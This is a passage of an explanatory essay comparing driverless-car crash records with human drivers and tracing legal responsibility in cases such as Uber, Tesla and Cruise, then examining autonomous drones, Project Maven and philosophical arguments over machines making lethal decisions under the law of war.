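|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, to September 2025 | Crashes in four counties, matched by place, day and hour | 82% fewer injury crashes; 90% fewer with serious or fatal injury | Waymo |
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Police-reported crashes, same vehicle types, road types and locations | 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | Waymo |
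| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same areas and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | IIHS |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims against human drivers, including those in new cars | 92% fewer injury claims; 90% fewer than drivers of new cars | Waymo and Swiss Re |

Comparing Waymo's taxis with human drivers without accounting for the time of day would have made the fleet look worse than it was. Waymo drives about four times as large a share of its miles overnight as people do, and human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the overall average. Scanlon and colleagues found that people driving at the same places and times as the fleet would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as the general population.

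The insurers' institute had no evident reason to favor Waymo, and it found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the company's own figure. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also breaks down the 68% reduction by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. These results are based on just 64 driverless crashes, which the researchers had to classify by hand.

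Companies other than Waymo do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports to the regulator by comparing types of crash, which does not require mileage. This method cannot show how often the cars crash. Good results for Waymo are therefore no evidence that another company's cars are safe.

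Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection from critics, that new cars with expensive sensors will do better than a national fleet full of old ones, largely because they have automatic emergency braking. The insurance study undercuts much of this objection, since Waymo's advantage was almost as large over drivers of the latest models.

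Empty cars may also bias the comparison. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the taxis often drive without passengers between trips. An empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant, so Waymo's injury count would be lower even if its cars drove no better. This cannot account for most of the gap, because Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened and 93% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

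Waymo also adjusts the human injury figures upwards to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, its 82% advantage on injuries would fall to about 74%, which is still large.

### From the average driver to the careful one

All of these studies compare Waymo with drivers in general. Streetsblog USA (2026) regards the human record as far too low a bar, and beating it would not be enough to meet the British standard. None of the studies measured careful drivers separately, but their results allow an estimate. If the fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than average, careful drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver to match it. Their crash rate is probably not that low, because the count includes crashes that other people cause, such as when a careful driver waiting at a red light is hit from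 behind.

Waymo has tested its software against a model of a driver who is never impaired and never looks away. In simulations Waymo published in 2022, based on a small set of real fatal crashes, the software prevented 75% of the collisions and the model driver prevented 62.5%. This is closer to the right comparison, though Waymo chose the model and ran the test.

Driverless cars can have a very low crash rate and still keep making mistakes that no careful driver would repeat. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled its software to correct the fault, but the district reported further violations afterwards. Nobody was hurt, so the violations barely affect the injury statistics, but a human driver with that record would probably lose her licence.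 Because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, a mistake one motorist might make once can recur across a city until engineers find the cause.

For this reason, Britain seems right to judge behaviour as well as outcomes. Crash rates show whether a fleet makes the roads safer overall, while an examiner, or a police officer beside a school bus, can see whether the car drives as a careful person would.

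### Who answered for the crashes

Responsibility depends first on who was driving. The person at the wheel is still driving when using driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, while nobody on board is driving a driverless car. Someone who mistakes driver assistance for self-driving may stop watching the road. British regulations of July 2026 therefore reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised vehicles, as the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains.

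On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and a paid operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

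The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, and Arizona for weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

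The safety driver had a clear duty to watch the road, and Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped. But people are bad at the job the company had given her, watching a road for hours while a machine drives. Some critics call her a moral crumple zone, Madeleine Clare Elish's term for the nearby human who takes the blame for a failure of the wider system.

In *Benavides v. Tesla* a civil jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and the carmaker. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to look for his phone. The car passed a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest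 to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

Tesla has appealed. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that Benavides' estate and Angulo argue the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot had defects and that McGee had been misled about its safety. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, which they say exceed a limit in Florida law and discourage useful innovation. Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that on November 9, 2026, Tesla was still asking the appeal court to set the verdict aside and blaming McGee's recklessness.

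The verdict, if it stands, does not remove McGee's duty as the driver, and the jury assigned him the larger share of the blame. The jury held Tesla responsible for selling a system that encouraged him to neglect that duty and did too little to prevent it.

The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, had no driver, so no such division was possible. A human motorist hit her first, threw her into the taxi's path and fled. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

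The taxi thus failed the careful driver's standard in its second movement, however one judges the first collision. The consequences fell on the company, Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits within weeks, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other leaders. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal regulator. In 2024 it also admitted filing a false report that left out the dragging, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Both payments were penalties for incomplete or false reporting, not for the driving.

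### How the duty passes from driver to company

Britain's Act assigns the driving duty before anything goes wrong by requiring each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* describes this entity as the organisation legally responsible for the driving system and its continuing compliance. The ministry's draft likewise makes a regulated company responsible for keeping the car up to the ten principles.

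A passenger's legal responsibility depends on the type of car. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* compares the Act's two modes with levels on the usual automation scale. In a car roughly at level 3, a "user-in-charge" sits ready to take over. She cannot be prosecuted for how the car behaves while the system drives, but she must resume control when prompted and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. In a car at level 4 or 5 with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey. If the system runs a red light, the regulator can fine the entity behind the system, demand changes or withdraw the authorisation.

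Victims do not have to wait for that process. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, the kind of conduct that Cruise admitted. Many of these provisions were not yet in force in early 2026, and the government aims to complete the system in 2027.

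In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to cite, because the state's rules for moving violations assumed a human driver. Under a state law that took effect on July 1, 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice adds to the record that the department can consult when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit, but it is not itself a fine. The department has used its power over permits to take every driverless Cruise taxi off the state's roads in a single day.

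## Autonomous drones and the rules that bind a soldier

A driverless taxi that kills someone has failed at its job, but a soldier may kill lawfully. Casualty figures are therefore much less useful for judging drones than for judging taxis. Under the law of war, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attacker aimed at, how much civilian harm he expected and what he did to avoid it. If no person looks at the target before the attack, people have to make these judgments before launch or leave some of them to a camera and a small computer.

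### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. They gave off no radio signals and had no link to the people who launched them. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which relays a New York Times investigation, the operators had not designated a target and left the software to find something in a category it could recognise. As one drone came in, the software selected an object, most likely the station's propane tanks.

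The drone did not reach them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died later of their injuries.

Most of this account comes from one side in the war. The Times relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and the team that examined the wreckage. The American chipmaker Nvidia provided some outside confirmation when it recognised its Jetson Orin in photographs of the recovered hardware. The Jetson Orin is a minicomputer for students and robot builders that sells from $249. Nvidia's identification confirms that some Russian drones carried the computer, but not what the computer did.

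*Rosja testuje nową broń AI*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that the absence of antennas on the recovered drones would prove little by itself, because a drone without an antenna may be following a route set before launch. The contents of the Nvidia modules are stronger evidence of autonomy. They were unencrypted, and Ukrainian specialists say they could read both the terrain images used for navigation and the code specifying which kinds of object to attack.

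Accounts differ on which drones these modules came from. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, places one in the wreckage. Tom's Hardware mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while Rzeczpospolita reports that the two drones the Times journalists saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. The description of the July 6 attack may therefore be partly inferred from similar aircraft. The inference is plausible, since Russia had reportedly begun AI-guided test flights of this model, the Molniya, in May. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though in the Polish account she said this only applied if the findings were confirmed.

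Even by Ukraine's account, the software made only the final choice of target. Operators had directed the drone to a specific petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts a weapon as autonomous if its user does not choose, or even know, the specific target and the precise time and place of the strike. The Zaporizhzhia drone fits that definition, although the people who launched it had limited its choice of target to roughly the station's forecourt.

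The three people died because the drone missed. The accounts give no sign that the software mistook them for a target. It may have recognised the propane tanks correctly and still flown into a wall, as a human pilot might. A miss can still breach the duty of precaution, which covers the choice of weapon and how it is used. That includes the decision to fly an experimental drone low past people's homes. A pilot who noticed people sheltering there could have turned away, but on this drone only the software could have done so, and the code investigators described listed things to attack.

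A direct hit might have been unlawful too. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, permits attacks on an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A petrol station that serves only local residents does not meet this test, though one that fuels army trucks may. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reports that the software could recognise various civilian objects, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. A propane tank at an army depot looks much like one at a neighbourhood garage, so software could identify propane tanks perfectly and still attack civilian property because the people who chose the target category and the place made a mistake.

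### Weapons on either side of the line

Russian and Ukrainian pilots have used a more limited technique, last-mile autonomy, for about two years. Once the pilot has marked a target on the video feed, the software stays locked on to it even if jamming cuts the radio link. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

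A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target. But he has already judged what he is attacking, whereas nobody judged the object in Zaporizhzhia. According to Hindustan Times, the two kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. Investigators may be able to tell them apart only from the wreckage.

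This makes earlier reports of autonomous attacks hard to assess. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, was among the weapons that had pursued retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. It did not establish that the drones were operating autonomously in those attacks, or that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, but many newspapers reported the attacks as the first time a robot had hunted people by itself. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

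Ukraine's claims go further, but they also lack public proof. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He also said that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. If he is right, the Zaporizhzhia strike was not the first time an autonomous drone had killed people in this war. The defence ministry, however, said in September 2026 that a human decides when to use AI guidance. Both statements could be true if people mark the targets for most drones but not for a few.

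### Recognising a lawful target

To apply the principle of distinction to people, a drone must tell who is a lawful target, not just detect a human shape. Members of the enemy's armed forces are lawful targets, with exceptions such as medics, and so are civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. A uniform helps identify a fighter, but many fighters do not wear one. A rifle is a weaker sign in places where farmers carry them. Software must use such signs to estimate how likely it is that a person is a lawful target, and somebody must decide how high that likelihood has to be before the drone attacks.

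Accuracy figures can be misleading here. Suppose a drone watches a town of 2,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants and 1,900 are civilians. Its classifier, the program that sorts people into the two groups, is right 95% of the time about each group. It correctly flags 95 of the combatants. It also gets 5% of the civilians wrong and flags 95 of them. The share of flagged people who really are combatants is

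(0.95 × 100) ÷ (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,900) = 95 ÷ 190 = 50%.

Half of the people the drone would attack are civilians. The classifier has not become worse; there are simply 19 civilians for every combatant, so a small error rate among civilians produces as many flags as a high success rate among combatants. The same program gives very different results in other places:

| Combatants among 2,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
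|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

A developer who tests the program on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians would get the result in the bottom row and might think the program ready for the town. For 95% of the people flagged in the town to be combatants, a program that finds 95 combatants could flag only five of the 1,900 civilians, an error rate of about 0.26%.

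A second look helps if it gives new information. If another sensor were also 95% accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, requiring both to agree would leave about 90 combatants and five civilians. In practice, the errors are often related. A man carrying a long-handled tool may look armed to two cameras and in the next hundred video frames.

The 95% assumption is also high. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses software to find objects in drone footage and other imagery, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly recognise a tank 84% of the time. Tanks are much easier to tell from civilian vehicles than fighters in ordinary clothes are from civilians.

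The enemy also tries to cause errors. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. In Zaporizhzhia, people have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If a disguise makes soldiers look like civilians, a drone programmed to find them anyway will also flag more civilians as soldiers.

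A human soldier with the same error rates would do no better in the town. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a 50% chance clearly counts as doubt. A careful soldier would therefore respond to a flag by watching for longer, asking a colleague or shouting a warning. A drone could meet the same requirement by calling a person. But if it has no radio link and must attack or crash before its battery runs out, it has few ways to resolve the doubt.

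### Surrender, wounds and the worth of a target

Attacking even a correctly identified combatant can be unlawful. The law protects anyone who clearly intends to surrender and anyone too wounded or sick to fight, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Unlike a tank, which remains a military target until someone destroys or captures it, a soldier can gain this protection by raising his hands.

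In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argued that recognising surrender often requires interpreting what people intend. Raised hands and a white cloth are easy cases. Soldiers may also drop their weapons, stop a vehicle or turn a gun away, but they can do any of these for other reasons. Some combatants fake surrender to get close enough to attack, which is a war crime. A drone programmed to stop for every raised hand would be easy to fool, but if it were programmed to ignore raised hands, it would kill people who had given up.

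A soldier can surrender to a drone when a person is watching through its camera. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its pilots broke off the attack, dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to Ukrainian lines. They had to understand an improvised gesture, decide that it was sincere and find a way to answer. Software might learn the most common gestures, but its developers would have few recordings of real surrenders to train it on.

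Wounds cause a similar difficulty. A man lying still in a field may be unconscious, asleep or aiming a rifle. Only the unconscious man is incapacitated, but all three may look the same from above. A medic could examine him. A drone could wait for him to move, but movement would not show that he was a threat, because an unconscious man might come round and crawl towards help.

The first step in judging proportionality is to estimate civilian deaths, a calculation that suits computers. Suppose a drone finds an army fuel truck parked near a bakery where ten people are queuing, and its software estimates that each of them has a 20% chance of dying in the blast. The expected number of civilian deaths is 10 × 0.2 = 2. Armed forces already use software to make such estimates, based on the warhead, the buildings and the direction of the blast.

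The attacker must then decide whether two deaths would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. That advantage may be great if the truck is about to supply tanks for an attack that night, but close to nothing if the tank crews surrendered an hour ago. The drone's camera shows the same picture in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing the commander's plans and recent news, which a drone without a radio link cannot receive. Even with this information, experienced commanders can disagree, and no treaty states how many civilian deaths destroying a fuel truck would justify.

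A commander could make much of this judgment before launch by forbidding any attack within, say, 100 metres of a civilian. That rule is easy to program and would have kept the drone from attacking the truck. It works best where civilians are rare, such as at sea or in an evacuated trench system. The longer a drone flies and the more varied the places it passes over, the more likely it is to meet a situation where the rule is wrong.

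The duty to take precautions may be the rule that machines follow best. An unmanned aircraft can fly closer to check a target, wait for a street to empty, and hold fire even if that means being shot down, when a pilot would fire first. These precautions depend on sound information, because an accurate weapon will still hit the wrong target if its coordinates are out of date. Military Times reports that a US missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, killing at least 168 people by Iranian and UN figures. According to preliminary findings, the coordinates came from intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school.

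### Ronald Arkin's argument for robot soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that comparing robots with a soldier who follows the law is too generous to real soldiers, who are often frightened, exhausted or angry about dead friends. He thought robots could eventually obey the law of war better than people do, although not perfectly.

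Arkin's main reason was that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast has a second or two to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a confused civilian, and if he waits he may die. A robot could wait until the driver's intent was clear, even if that meant losing some equipment. Arkin added that a robot has no desire for revenge, can combine information from many sensors, and would not keep to its first interpretation of a scene as people under stress do. His example was the US warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board.

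He also pointed to surveys of American troops in Iraq. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of autonomous weapons, cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A robot could record and report everything its sensors picked up. The overview also quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of robots in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

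Arkin also designed software to keep a robot within the law, which he called an "ethical governor" after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon, and works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's ordinary control program proposes an action, such as firing at a vehicle.
2. The governor collects the available evidence about the target, its surroundings and the certainty of the identification.
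3. It compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the proposal violates any of them, it blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether the robot's orders actually require force against this target. If they do not, it blocks the attack, even though no rule forbids it.
5. It estimates the damage from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for a combination that would destroy the target without excessive civilian harm. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
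6. Only then does it release the weapon.

The order of the steps makes holding fire the default. Another component, the "ethical adaptor", compares the damage after an attack with the damage the robot predicted. If the damage is worse, the adaptor raises a number that Arkin called guilt, and the robot loses the use of its weapons once this number passes a threshold. Arkin did not claim that the robot would feel anything.

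Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan tested the governor in a computer simulation. One scenario drew on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, in which American forces held fire on a large group of Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The software blocked the attack because its rules protected the cemetery. But the researchers assumed that the robot could recognise the fighters and the cemetery. In the town of 2,000 people, the governor's input would include 95 civilians labelled as combatants, and step 3 would not block an attack on them.

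### The replies to Arkin

The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey centered his reply on that weakness. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argued that no robot's sensors could reliably tell combatants from civilians, especially in wars against insurgents. He thought programmers also lacked a definition of a civilian to give the machine, so better cameras would not be enough. The law defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant, and leaves soldiers to apply this using common sense and their understanding of what people are doing.

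Sharkey also divided proportionality into an easy and a hard problem. The easy problem is to limit civilian harm by choosing a suitable weapon and aiming point, which step 5 does well. The hard problem is to decide whether the target justifies lethal force at all. Arkin's governor needs a figure for the military importance of the target before it can solve the easy problem, so a person must already have solved the hard one.

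Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, doubted that better engineering would help. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published the same year, he compared the decision to kill with a judge's verdict. Both require applying general rules to a particular person in circumstances that the people who wrote the rules could not foresee, and he thought a human had to make that judgment. Part of his argument concerns what a potential victim is owed, whatever the machine's error rate. He also made a practical argument that programmers cannot encode a fixed meaning for a word such as "excessive", because people continue to work out what it means as they apply it.

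Human Rights Watch added, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. Frightened soldiers may shoot too early, but pity has also led soldiers to refuse to fire on crowds. A government planning a massacre might prefer machines that cannot refuse. Arkin's governor would block an unlawful order, but the government could switch it off.

Arkin accepted much of the technical criticism. He agreed that existing robots could not be trusted to tell civilians from combatants in most settings, and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) he supported a moratorium until they could. He opposed a permanent ban because it would rule out a technology that might save civilians. He also expected robots to take on narrow tasks alongside human soldiers, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, so their rules would have to cover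 fewer situations. He told critics who demanded perfect judgment that people do not have it either, and that it was enough for robots to do better than human soldiers.

This last answer resembles the comparison between driverless cars and average drivers. A robot that commits fewer war crimes than ordinary soldiers may still fall below the standard the law sets for each soldier. Arkin could reply that a higher standard doesn't protect civilians if human soldiers keep failing to meet it. That is a good reason to take his proposal seriously, but it depends on a comparison nobody has made. Waymo's researchers could compare millions of driverless miles with police records, but no army publishes how often its soldiers wrongly attack civilians per encounter, and no comparable figure exists for autonomous drones.

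Arkin's best point, that a machine need not shoot first to save itself, also depends on how armies use the machine. It applies well to a robot at a checkpoint, but less well to a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself whether it hits a tank or a house and can wait only as long as its battery lasts. The drones in Zaporizhzhia, as far as investigators have described them, had cheap minicomputers and a list of objects to attack, with nothing resembling a governor. An army could get some of Arkin's benefits without giving up human decisions by using a governor to block a soldier's unlawful shot.

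### Project Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

No figures are available for autonomous drones, so the nearest statistical evidence is about software that helps people find targets, such as Project Maven, which picks out vehicles, people and other objects in surveillance footage. A person still decides whether to attack, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon.

In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the Maven software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat, who says he was going home with two friends after a day at an olive press, lost his right arm, and both friends died. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts the case from Barakat's interviews with the American broadcaster NPR and from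 Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about the people in it.

The study also compares American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, the military introduced Maven at Baledogle Airbase. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged strikes for two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

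| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths came from the higher toll per strike. The military wanted Maven to find more targets and speed up attacks, so an increase in strikes is consistent with Maven working as intended. The higher toll per strike is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI makes attacks more precise. A spokesperson for Palantir, which took over much of the work after Google withdrew in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's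 technology was critical to protecting civilians.

But the rules for strikes had changed too. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened them and let less senior officers approve attacks. The Intercept (2019) had already reported that strikes had at least tripled under Trump, without mentioning Maven as a cause. Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll of each one. The looser rules took effect before December 2017, so they also covered some of the strikes in the "before" column, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

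The counts are uncertain. Airwars relies largely on local reports, whose credibility it assesses, and much of its information on strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to its *US Forces in Somalia*. Airwars estimates there that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The study's two minimums add up to 104 in four years, more than the low end of Airwars' estimate for the whole campaign, perhaps because the study counts alleged strikes, a broader category. It can also be difficult to tell who carried out a strike. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* questions whether a Somali official's reference to "international partners" is enough to suggest American involvement, an inference that Airwars defends.

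The American military has its own reasons to undercount civilian deaths. In 2019 Amnesty International investigated five strikes in Somalia that had killed 14 people, and found substantial evidence that the US was responsible for at least four of the strikes. The administration claimed at the time that it had killed no civilians in the country. Africa Command, which runs US operations there, rejected Amnesty's findings.

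Maven's early software was also inaccurate. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Maven's developers first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, but Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept's article does not apply these accuracy figures to that country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

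To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with strikes made without it under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely releases this information. After a strike on February 2, 2024, it told Airwars and The Independent that an internal investigation had found no indication that AI played a part in the targeting. It has published no such answer for most of the 153 strikes in Somalia, so the study can show that civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived, but not how many deaths Maven caused or prevented.

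## Whether it matters that a machine has no reasons for killing

Suppose a drone does everything the law of war requires. Civilians have left the trench line below it, and the software correctly identifies an enemy sergeant carrying ammunition to his comrades. He is unhurt and has not tried to surrender. His death would help the attackers, and the drone kills him quickly. A rifleman could lawfully have shot him. Real robots will sometimes make mistakes, as The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out, and better ones may make fewer. But if the killing is wrong even when the drone makes no mistake, better engineering will not make it permissible.

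In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments against such weapons. The first is that machines will make moral mistakes, however good their sensors are. The second applies even to the drone that killed the sergeant.

### Whether moral judgment can be written as rules

The prediction about mistakes rests on three premises:

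1. Nobody can write morality down as a set of rules that someone with no moral sense could apply correctly in every case.
2. Reaching the right answer in every case therefore takes moral judgment as well as rules.
3. A computer can follow rules but cannot exercise moral judgment.
4. So an autonomous weapon will sometimes reach the wrong moral conclusion, even with perfect information.

The first premise owes most to the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that any moral code, however carefully written, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. For example, "Return what you borrow" is a good rule, but following it would seem wrong if the owner of a borrowed rifle were threatening to shoot his neighbour. An exception for serious danger helps, but somebody then has to judge which dangers are serious. Purves and colleagues point out that philosophers from otherwise opposed schools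 agree on this. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. W. D. Ross, who believed that people have several duties that can conflict, said they must study each situation and form an opinion about which duty matters more.

Purves and colleagues distinguish moral mistakes from empirical and practical ones, which better equipment can prevent. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an empirical mistake. If he recognises the camera but reacts too slowly to hold fire, his mistake is practical. He makes a moral mistake if he knows all the facts but weighs them badly, for example by accepting ten civilian deaths to destroy one truck. Purves and colleagues thought machines might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers, so their argument leaves open whether machines would behave worse overall.

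The third premise is less plausible than it once was. A neural network trained on thousands of commanders' decisions might agree with good officers about situations no manual covers. It might also fail unexpectedly in a new situation. This is a serious worry about reliability, but testing could reduce it.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, doubted that correct answers would be enough. He argued that rules might separate murder from lawful killing without capturing why murder is a great evil, which depends on its place among people's other moral and emotional responses. A machine could therefore classify every case correctly without understanding why the distinction matters.

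### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues built their other argument on that missing grasp:

1. Anyone who decides whether a person lives or dies must decide for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states. On one common view these are a belief and a desire; on another, the agent must take some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such states.
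4. A machine therefore never kills for the right reasons, even when the killing is otherwise justified.
5. So there is always a serious moral reason against using a machine to kill.

This conclusion is weaker than a call for a ban. Purves and colleagues claim that the objection always counts against using the machines, but they accept that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

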